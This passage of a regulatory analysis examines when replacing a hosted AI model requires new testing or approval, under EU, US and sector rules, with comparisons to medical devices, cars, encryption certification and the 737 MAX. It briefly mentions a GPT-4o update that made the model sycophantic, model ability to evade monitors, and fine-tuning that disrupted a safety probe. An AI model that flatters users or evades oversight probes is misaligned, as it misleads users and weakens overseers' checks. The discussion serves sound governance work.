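A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140. Small differences in score mean little because the test settings differed between models, but the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 is not small.

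Using loss as the trigger can also require too many assessments. Radar Digital reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Improvement on measures of capability did not speed up by as much.

The best argument for compute is that a company can estimate it before training, whereas it can test capability only once a model exists. Outsiders can also check compute more easily than a judgement that one model is "significantly" better than another. Compute is therefore still a sensible reason to run tests, but a low figure is a poor reason to skip them. Kaplan would combine three other measures: capability after all training, the ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

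None of these requirements would cover many of the changes that affect a deployer. For example, the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic came largely from new reward signals and probably involved no large increase in compute or capability.

### When the law applies

The European Union's AI Act sets different duties for general-purpose models and the products built on them. California and New York regulate only the developers of the largest models.

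| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI Act: duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act: Commission's power to fine those providers | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act: high-risk uses such as health insurance pricing | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 |

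The original AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems. The later dates in the table come from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Providers of general-purpose models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the duties for those models.

### Substantial modification in the EU

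The AI Act uses "provider" differently from the rest of this discussion. Under the Act, the provider of an AI *system* is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The insurer is therefore the legal provider of its own product, even though OpenAI or Anthropic supplies the model.

The insurer's claims assistant is probably not high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not claims handling. Suppose the insurer uses the same hosted model to build a second product that sets prices for individual health insurance customers. Before putting this product into service, the insurer must carry out a *conformity assessment*, a check that the product meets the Act's requirements for accuracy, robustness, human oversight and other matters. For this kind of product, the insurer does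 the assessment itself, without an outside body.

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system must undergo a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose.

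Replacing the model almost certainly affects matters the requirements cover, since the new model will make different errors. The insurer could argue that the product still complies, but to support that argument it would have to test the new model, which is much of the work of a new assessment.

The first condition offers a more practical way to avoid a new assessment. The insurer could plan for replacement models in its original assessment by naming the tests they must pass, the pass marks and the person who approves the result. A replacement that followed this plan would arguably not be a substantial modification.

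It is unclear how widely that argument applies. Article 43(4) expressly exempts pre-determined changes, but only in systems that continue to learn after release, and only if the technical documentation describes the changes to the system *and its performance*. A hosted model that the provider swaps for another doesn't learn in this sense, and nobody can describe the performance of a model that does not exist yet. But the general definition in Article 3(23) contains no such restriction. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, and a deployer should follow those over its own reading. US rules for medical devices contain a more developed version of the same idea.

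The insurer could also lose an exemption if it is forced to replace the model. High-risk products already in service when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The Act's preamble equates such a change with a substantial modification. If the insurer launches its pricing product before the duties begin and the provider retires the model in 2028, the replacement could bring the product under the full rules for the first time.

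### Who becomes responsible for a modified model

A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model might take on the legal duties of a model provider. Under the rough test in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Even then, the duties cover only the modification.

The insurer is nowhere near that limit. Suppose it fine-tunes a model of 100 billion parameters on 10,000 claim letters of 1,000 tokens each, and goes through them three times. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token, this takes

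6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10⁷ = 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations

If the original training took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, a third of that is about 1.7 × 10²⁵, roughly a million times more than the insurer used for its fine-tune. If the original figure is secret, the insurer can, under the guidelines, compare its fine-tune with a third of a fixed threshold instead. The lowest such threshold is 10²³ operations, and the fine-tune used far less than a third of that.

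This limit spares small companies much paperwork, but staying within it is little evidence of safety. Shire and Kim disrupted a probe with only 25 steps of fine-tuning. The insurer remains responsible for testing its product, whether or not it counts as a model provider.

The same guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as a single model. Several snapshots that behave quite differently can therefore legally count as one model, although the provider must keep the documentation up to date.

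### Model Reports under the Code of Practice

Providers of the most capable models must also assess *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harms. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belong to this group. These providers can follow the Commission's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company does so. OpenAI (2026) published it in May and said the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

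The Code requires a Model Report for each such model, and its rules on updates come closer to those of a safety case than anything in the companies' own policies. A provider must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. The Code gives examples:

- further training, new tools or more computing time per answer have materially changed the model's capabilities;
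- people are using the model in materially different ways;
- a serious incident has occurred;
- new findings have undermined the evaluations.

If the provider deliberately changes the model, it must finish updating the model's report before the changed version goes on the market. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model has not changed.

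The Code lets a provider rely on its full assessment of an earlier model if the new model is "similarly safe or safer". Broadly, the new model must score no higher on quick capability tests, and the provider must know of no material differences in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. These conditions suit a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model much better than an upgrade. METR (2025) includes a section on similarly safe or safer models in an example framework that companies can adapt.

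The Model Report goes to the Commission's AI Office, and a deployer has no right to see it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The largest developers must include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't define a substantial modification, but these developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is large enough to require a new report. They must also review those frameworks once a year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

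When developers choose what triggers a new assessment, they can update the trigger as the technology changes. A company can also choose a trigger that its routine updates never reach, although it has to make that choice publicly.

The law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Kaplan's disclosure implies that this excludes many leading models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below the threshold, even though some of them advanced the frontier. The legal count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so whether a particular model is exempt depends on what Anthropic included in its figure. Anthropic publishes system cards for its releases anyway, but a less careful developer with equally efficient methods could legally publish nothing.

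New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold and, since its amendment, largely follows California's law. However, it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days.

Neither law would help with the insurer's products. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A new model that overcharges diabetic customers without anyone noticing falls well below that threshold.

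### Guidance for banks

American banks had rules for replacing models long before language models existed. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator issued guidance, SR 11-7, in which they told banks to validate a model before use, validate material changes, and review each model at least once a year. The guidance also covered models from outside suppliers. A bank had to validate its own use of the product, monitor the results, and have a contingency plan in case the supplier stopped offering or supporting the model.

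The last requirement anticipated the retirement of hosted models by more than a decade. But the regulators replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026, and Srivastava reports that footnote 3 of the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI.

US model-risk guidance therefore applies when a bank changes a statistical credit model, but not when it changes the language model in its customer service agent. The exclusion is understandable, because the guidance's methods were designed for numerical forecasts and not for systems that write letters. Still, validating changes and planning for a supplier's withdrawal make as much sense for a language model, and a bank can keep doing both. The exclusion also doesn't free banks from their general duty to manage risks or from the separate 2023 guidance on outside suppliers.

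### A replaced model under a high-risk product

Suppose that in 2028 the provider retires the model behind the insurer's health insurance pricing product. The insurer is responsible for reassessing the product. It must decide whether the replacement is a substantial modification, and it should expect to repeat the conformity assessment unless its original assessment planned for the change. Because the insurer also uses the product, it must update any outdated information in its *fundamental rights impact assessment*, which examines how the product could harm the people it affects.

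The provider must document the new model and assess any systemic risks it poses. The provider doesn't have to test whether the model sets fair insurance prices.

Under Article 53, the provider must give the insurer enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet its own legal duties. The minimum list includes the model's architecture, input and output formats, acceptable uses and a description of its training data. Signatories of the Code of Practice also commit to answering reasonable requests for further information, normally within 14 days. But the list does not include safety scores for each snapshot or a comparison with the previous model, and it does not require the provider to announce a change in advance.

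The outcome depends on what changed:

| Change | Insurer's position | Provider's duty to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Announced retirement and replacement | Reassess, unless the original assessment planned for it | Documentation of the new model |
| Silent update to the weights | Same duty, but the insurer may not know | Up-to-date documentation, with no deadline for telling the insurer |
| Changed filter or serving software | Reassess if compliance is affected | Often none, if the documentation stays accurate |
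| New system prompt by the insurer | Reassess if unplanned and compliance is affected | None |

The hardest case is a silent update, in which the developer replaces the model's weights without warning. Article 25 makes a third party the legal provider of a high-risk product if it substantially modifies that product. The insurer could argue that the developer did so by replacing the weights. The developer would reply that it changed a general-purpose model and never touched the insurer's product. The developer's argument seems stronger, because the Act regulates models and systems separately. The insurer must correct a product that no longer complies, whoever caused the problem.

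EU financial law helps the insurer more than the AI Act does. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to insurers since January 2025, requires contracts for critical or important technology services to include notice periods. The supplier must also report developments that could materially affect its ability to deliver the agreed service, and the insurer needs an exit plan. Retiring a model plainly falls within these rules if the product supports a critical function, but a subtle change in how the model answers may not, unless the contract specifies the quality of the answers.

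Fewer rules protect against harm from the claims assistant that the insurer actually runs. The AI Act doesn't require a conformity assessment for it, and developers' policies don't cover its harms. EU data protection law does require an impact assessment, because the assistant processes medical details on a large scale, and the insurer must review that assessment whenever the risk changes. The insurer would have good reason for a review if a new model might reveal one customer's details to another. No comparable rule requires the insurer to retest how often the assistant approves fraudulent claims.

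For the pricing product, the insurer can use its contract to fill some of these gaps. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the maker of a high-risk product and the suppliers of its components, covering the information and technical access the maker needs. The insurer could ask for advance notice of changes to weights and filters, time to test both versions side by side, and the provider's own results for each snapshot. The Act leaves the details to the two parties, so a small insurer that buys access on standard terms may get little of this.

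## How other regulated industries re-approve changed products

Regulators of medical devices, cars, encryption software and aircraft have long had to decide how much of an approval still holds after a product changes. Their rules are more detailed than those in AI law, and some of their failures are well documented.

### Change plans for AI medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer must generally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Most AI devices use the *510(k)* route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting the time the manufacturer takes to answer questions. A company that retrained its model every few months would spend much of the year waiting for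 FDA decisions.

A *predetermined change control plan* lets the manufacturer obtain permission for a set of future changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, divides the plan into three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the performance the changed device must reach.
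- The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against fixed pass marks and release it.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. After that, the manufacturer decides whether a change fits the plan, and can release it without a new application if it passes the tests. If a change fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the cause, it must record the failure and abandon the change. Departing from the plan generally makes the device illegal to sell.

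A manufacturer can reuse its original test methods and run only some of the original tests if it justifies the choice. It must keep the test data separate from the training data. It must compare the changed device with both the original and the most recent previous version, which guards against a gradual decline.

Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, has been through this process. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. Its developers also had to show that it did no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

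The changes in a plan must be few, specific and testable, and must not alter the device's intended use. Retraining on new patient data can qualify, as can accepting images from another make of scanner. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that a plan does not permit "unrestricted model replacement".

Few manufacturers use these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025 and found that only 43 (5.4%) had a plan. Public documents for 72% of those plans mentioned all the recommended elements, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Dabek and colleagues could not identify what kept manufacturers from using the plans.

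It is also unclear how safe the resulting changes are. The AHA's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study in which 60 of 950 AI devices accounted for 182 recalls, with about 43% of the recalls occurring within a year of authorisation. Those figures don't separate changed devices from unchanged ones. *AEGIS* points out that gradual degradation is not a reportable event, so the FDA's adverse event database would not capture a slow decline in accuracy either.

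### Medical devices built on another company's model

A manufacturer that builds a medical device on a hosted model faces the same problem as the insurer and must also satisfy a regulator. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on such devices, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which invites comments and sets no rules. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device rather than rely on an evaluation of the underlying model alone.

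The FDA asks how manufacturers of medical devices that use generative AI should detect and respond to updates by the model's developer. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the underlying model may affect when a device refuses a request and how it formats its answers. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the options for handling changes range from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to prior FDA authorisation. Prior authorisation works only if the manufacturer can delay the change. A manufacturer cannot delay an unannounced update, and when a model is retired, it can delay switching to a replacement only until the old model shuts down.

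Another proposal is a *master file*, in which a model's developer would give the FDA confidential information that device manufacturers could cite in their applications. The file could cover known failures in healthcare, results for different groups of patients and commitments to announce updates, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). It would help most if the developer updated it for every model snapshot. But filing would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges in its paper that developers have little incentive to disclose such information.

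Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies apply to the FDA, suggested in 2024 that manufacturers rerun a performance test every night to catch unannounced model changes. This is the same idea as canary prompts. Innolitics also favours accepting less evidence before approval in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, which the FDA says it is considering. Lenz observes in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the FDA has suggested this for other devices but has been reluctant to do it in practice.

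A manufacturer can reduce the problem by giving the language model less to do. According to McGuireWoods, the FDA cleared diabetes software from UpDoc in December 2025, and the company calls it the first cleared software device with a patient-facing language model. The software talks to patients and carries out a treatment plan their clinician specified. Innolitics describes the design as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol. A new language model could not rewrite the protocol, but it could still record a blood sugar reading of 180 as 108, so the manufacturer would need to retest the conversational layer.

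Formal rules may take years. Covington points out that the FDA published its first discussion paper on changing AI devices in 2019 and its main guidance several years later, although it authorised the first change plans as early as 2020.

### Vehicle software updates

Carmakers update the software in vehicles that customers already own. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires approval of the manufacturer's process for these updates as well as the vehicle. An approval authority or its technical service audits the process and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years.

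The manufacturer then assesses each update itself. If the update doesn't affect any approved system, the manufacturer records why and releases it. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority, which may extend the existing approval or require a new one. The waiting time therefore depends mainly on how the manufacturer classifies the update, and the audit is partly meant to check those classifications.

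Software identification numbers link each approval to the software it covers. The number for steering, which UN Regulation 79 covers, would begin with "RX79", followed by the manufacturer's code for the steering software, as UL Solutions' *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156* explains. The manufacturer must be able to show which software versions each number includes. An update to the steering software can then lead to a new steering approval without reopening the brake approval, provided the update doesn't affect the brakes.

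Hosted models have no equivalent for their filters and serving software. If providers published a version number for each, the insurer could at least see that a filter had changed and rerun the tests that depend on it.

The regulation also requires a way to recover when an update fails or is interrupted, such as restoring the previous software. This requirement doesn't cover updates that install correctly but make the car behave badly, which the manufacturer has to find through testing and monitoring.

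The rules left a gap for cars already on the road. Zastrow (2021), speaking for the carmaker Stellantis, pointed out that type approval law covers the vehicle model, while national registration laws cover each registered car. He asked governments to harmonise those laws so that manufacturers could deliver updates that affect an approval. The numbering has also caused confusion, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* summarises a document that clarifies when the amended regulation requires an identification number.

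### Security certificates that lag behind fixes

US federal agencies must protect sensitive data with encryption software or hardware validated under a government standard, currently FIPS 140-3. An independent laboratory tests the product, called a *cryptographic module*, and then a joint US and Canadian programme reviews the laboratory's report. The certificate applies to a particular version, so even a security fix can produce an unvalidated version.

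The programme began reviewing modules under FIPS 140-3 in 2022, but had validated only 19 by February 2024, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. To shorten the queue, it issued interim certificates after a less rigorous review. These certificates are valid for two years instead of the usual five, as atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* explains.

At a conference in October 2025, Lawlor (2025) reported that 236 modules were in the government's part of the process and that about 15 people worked on the programme. The programme had issued seven validations in August and September and aimed to clear the queue by mid-2026. In July 2026, FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, counted 285 modules in active review and another 234 in laboratory testing.

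FedRAMP reported 614 completed certifications. That implies an average of about 20 a month since February 2024, and at that pace the 285 modules in review would take 14 months. The programme may now be working faster than its average, so this is a rough estimate.

All certificates under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, lost their active status on 21 September 2026, whether or not a replacement was ready. Agencies may keep using the old modules in existing systems. FedRAMP told cloud companies without an approved replacement that they could stay on the old module or adopt the new one before its approval, but had to track either choice as an open vulnerability. It said it "cannot and will not help you make a decision here". The insurer would be in much the same position if its old model were due to retire before it finished testing the new one.

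Security fixes make the conflict more serious. SafeLogic's *FedRAMP 20x Makes Cryptography Compliance Process Easier* says that a supplier might patch a critical flaw in a day and then need up to two years to recertify the module. SafeLogic has a commercial interest because it sells such modules, but the government also acknowledges the problem. FedRAMP's *Strengthening the use of cryptography to secure federal cloud systems* (2024) cites Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, as the kind of vulnerability that companies may need to patch before they can fully retest.

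FedRAMP now generally prefers a patched but unvalidated cryptographic module to a validated one with a known flaw. A cloud company can follow an *update stream*, which delivers patches to a validated module as soon as they are ready. The encryption project Bouncy Castle (2025) began offering one in August 2025, on the condition that the cryptographic functions stay the same. In October 2026, FedRAMP clarified in *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) that update streams don't cover new algorithms.

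An old certificate can be worse than none if it keeps a dangerous version in use. If a provider offers the insurer a snapshot that resists a newly discovered attack, waiting 113 days to complete every test might expose more customers to the attack than switching early would. The insurer could switch after testing the most serious risks and set a deadline for the remaining tests. This reasoning applies only to a narrow fix, not to a new model generation, which is closer to a new algorithm than to a patch.

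*Common Criteria*, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, handles changes through *Assurance Continuity* (2021). The developer writes an impact analysis report. If the change is minor, the certification body can extend the certificate to the new version, a process called *maintenance*. A major change requires re-evaluation, although the laboratory can reuse earlier results that still apply. CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025) provides for both maintenance and re-evaluation in Sweden.

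In Japan, a change qualifies for maintenance only if the developer can verify, without an outside evaluation, that it doesn't harm the certified security. After several rounds of maintenance, IPA, the certification body, also requires the developer to consider the total change since the version it first certified. The same rule would suit the insurer's small edits to its system prompt. Maintenance doesn't postpone the certificate's expiry date, according to IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance*, so even a product with only minor changes eventually needs a new evaluation.

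### The Boeing 737 MAX

An aircraft design needs a *type certificate*, which shows that it meets the safety rules. When a manufacturer changes a certified design, it can apply to amend the certificate instead of seeking a new one. Under the US *changed product rule*, the changed aircraft must in principle meet the latest safety requirements. The older requirements can still apply if the change is not significant, to parts the change doesn't affect, or where meeting the new requirements would be impractical or add little safety. The manufacturer proposes how to classify the change, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides.

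Boeing used this route for the 737 MAX, an update of a design the FAA first certified in 1967. The approval took from 2012 to 2017. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which made its nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

MCAS acted on the reading of a single sensor. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser at one time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and extended its use to lower speeds. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise a false activation and counter it within seconds. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings set off MCAS repeatedly on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months.

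In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions, reported that Boeing's certification documents had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function. Information about MCAS was scattered across several documents, and some of it was out of date. The panel recommended changing the rule so that regulators assess every change in the context of the whole aircraft.

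Treating the MAX as a modification limited the review. The aircraft kept an older cockpit warning system that did not fully meet newer requirements. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, which gave it a strong commercial reason to keep the differences small. It also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

The changed product rule was only one of the causes. MCAS was new, so the review covered it, but the FAA had delegated much of that review to Boeing employees. Even a review for an entirely new certificate might have missed the fault, given the same delegation and the same assumptions about pilots.

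The insurer could make a similar mistake without replacing its model. Suppose it tests the assistant with a payment limit of €500, then raises the limit to €2,000 without updating its safety analysis because the software has not changed. The chance of a wrong decision might be the same, but the worst single loss would be four times as large. The safety analysis has to account for that increase, as Boeing's should have when MCAS was made able to do more.

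### How a hosted model compares

These rules all rely on conditions that a hosted model may not meet.

| Product | Who makes the change | Old version after the change | Scope for limited retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI medical device with a change plan | Manufacturer | Manufacturer can keep it | Some, though a retrained model needs new performance tests |
| Vehicle software | Manufacturer | Manufacturer can keep it | Good where systems are separate |
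| Encryption module | Supplier, but the user can often delay installation | Still runs, perhaps with a known flaw | Good if the cryptographic functions are unchanged |
| Aircraft | Manufacturer | Older aircraft keep flying | Less than Boeing's documents suggested |
| Hosted model | Provider | Unavailable after retirement | Poor inside the model, good for separate server checks |

In most of these cases, the company that holds the approval also controls the change, so it can delay a release until the tests are complete or cancel it if they fail. The insurer can refuse a particular successor, but it cannot keep the old model past the retirement date, so it would then have to turn the assistant off or move to another untested model.

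The closest match is a cloud company that uses someone else's encryption module. The company doesn't write the patches or control when certificates expire, but it can keep running the old module while it decides what to do. FedRAMP listed this as an option in July 2026.

A manufacturer that owns its model can also run the old and new versions side by side at any time. If a doctor reports a strange result a year after an update, the manufacturer can check whether the original version would have given the same result, whereas the insurer can look only at the answers it saved.

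Separability is the hardest condition to meet. A car's steering and brakes have separate software and approvals, but a language model uses the same weights to detect fraud, protect medical details and write letters, so an update meant to improve one can alter the others. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, for example, resistance to text attacks and resistance to image attacks changed in opposite directions. The insurer therefore has to retest both whenever either changes.

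The insurer can still separate the model from the systems around it. A payment limit on the server is like UpDoc's fixed protocol, because the model cannot change it. But the 737 MAX shows why the model and those systems also need to be tested together. MCAS and the tail's motor each worked as designed, but their combined response to a false sensor reading was dangerous.

### Arguments for and against agreeing changes in advance

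The best practical argument for a change plan is that it saves time. Suppose a medical device runs on a Claude model and the manufacturer needs a new 510(k) clearance for each replacement. Even if the manufacturer had finished every test and applied on the day it received the retirement notice, the FDA's 90-day target would run 30 days past Anthropic's 60-day notice period. If the device ran on an OpenAI model with six months' notice, the manufacturer would have about 93 days to choose a replacement, test it and apply. A plan that covered the replacement would remove the wait for the FDA, but the tests would take as long as before.

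A plan also fixes the pass marks before anyone knows which model has to meet them, and they are harder to adjust once a regulator has approved them. If the insurer instead sets them two weeks before a retirement date, its managers will be tempted to choose marks that the only available successor can meet. Boeing's promise to Southwest created a similar temptation, because admitting that MCAS mattered could have cost Boeing money.

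However, a change plan can only cover changes that somebody foresees. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to the change plans that the European Commission has proposed for medical devices. These plans resemble the AI Act's pre-determined changes. The paper adds that developers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate their changes when they apply, and that US experience shows a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept.

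The insurer knows roughly when its general-purpose model will be retired, but it can't list which behaviours will change with the next one. A description of modifications is supposed to list those changes, and writing "replace the model with a newer one" would give almost no information about the new system.

A defender of change plans could reply that the tests matter more than the description. The FDA says that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes. If a replacement model passes thorough tests of everything the device does, perhaps it doesn't matter how its weights differ from the old model's. This is the strongest argument for extending plans to hosted models, and it may be right for a narrow product. For example, UpDoc's language model has to collect a limited range of facts from patients, and a manufacturer could test most of that.

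For a product with open-ended conversations, the reply is less convincing, because a plan also limits testing to the dangers somebody thought of in advance. A change plan written in March 2025 using OpenAI's own release tests would have let the sycophantic GPT-4o update through with a regulator's prior approval. Pass marks should also come from a statement of what the device has to do, but Lenz points out that the FDA's paper doesn't explain how to write one for a device whose outputs vary so much.

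Repeated attempts can weaken a plan further. Suppose an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If the insurer tries ten unsafe combinations of model and prompt, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The insurer would need to limit the number of attempts or reserve a fresh set of test prompts for the final candidate.

A change plan is therefore a reasonable way to approve a replacement model where other controls limit the harm and the tests cover most of what the product does. The insurer could let any successor that passes the agreed tests settle small claims under a daily payment cap. The health insurance pricing product has nothing comparable to limit unfair treatment, so its plan should fix the minimum tests in advance but leave the decision to people who have examined the new model, including for problems the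 plan doesn't mention.
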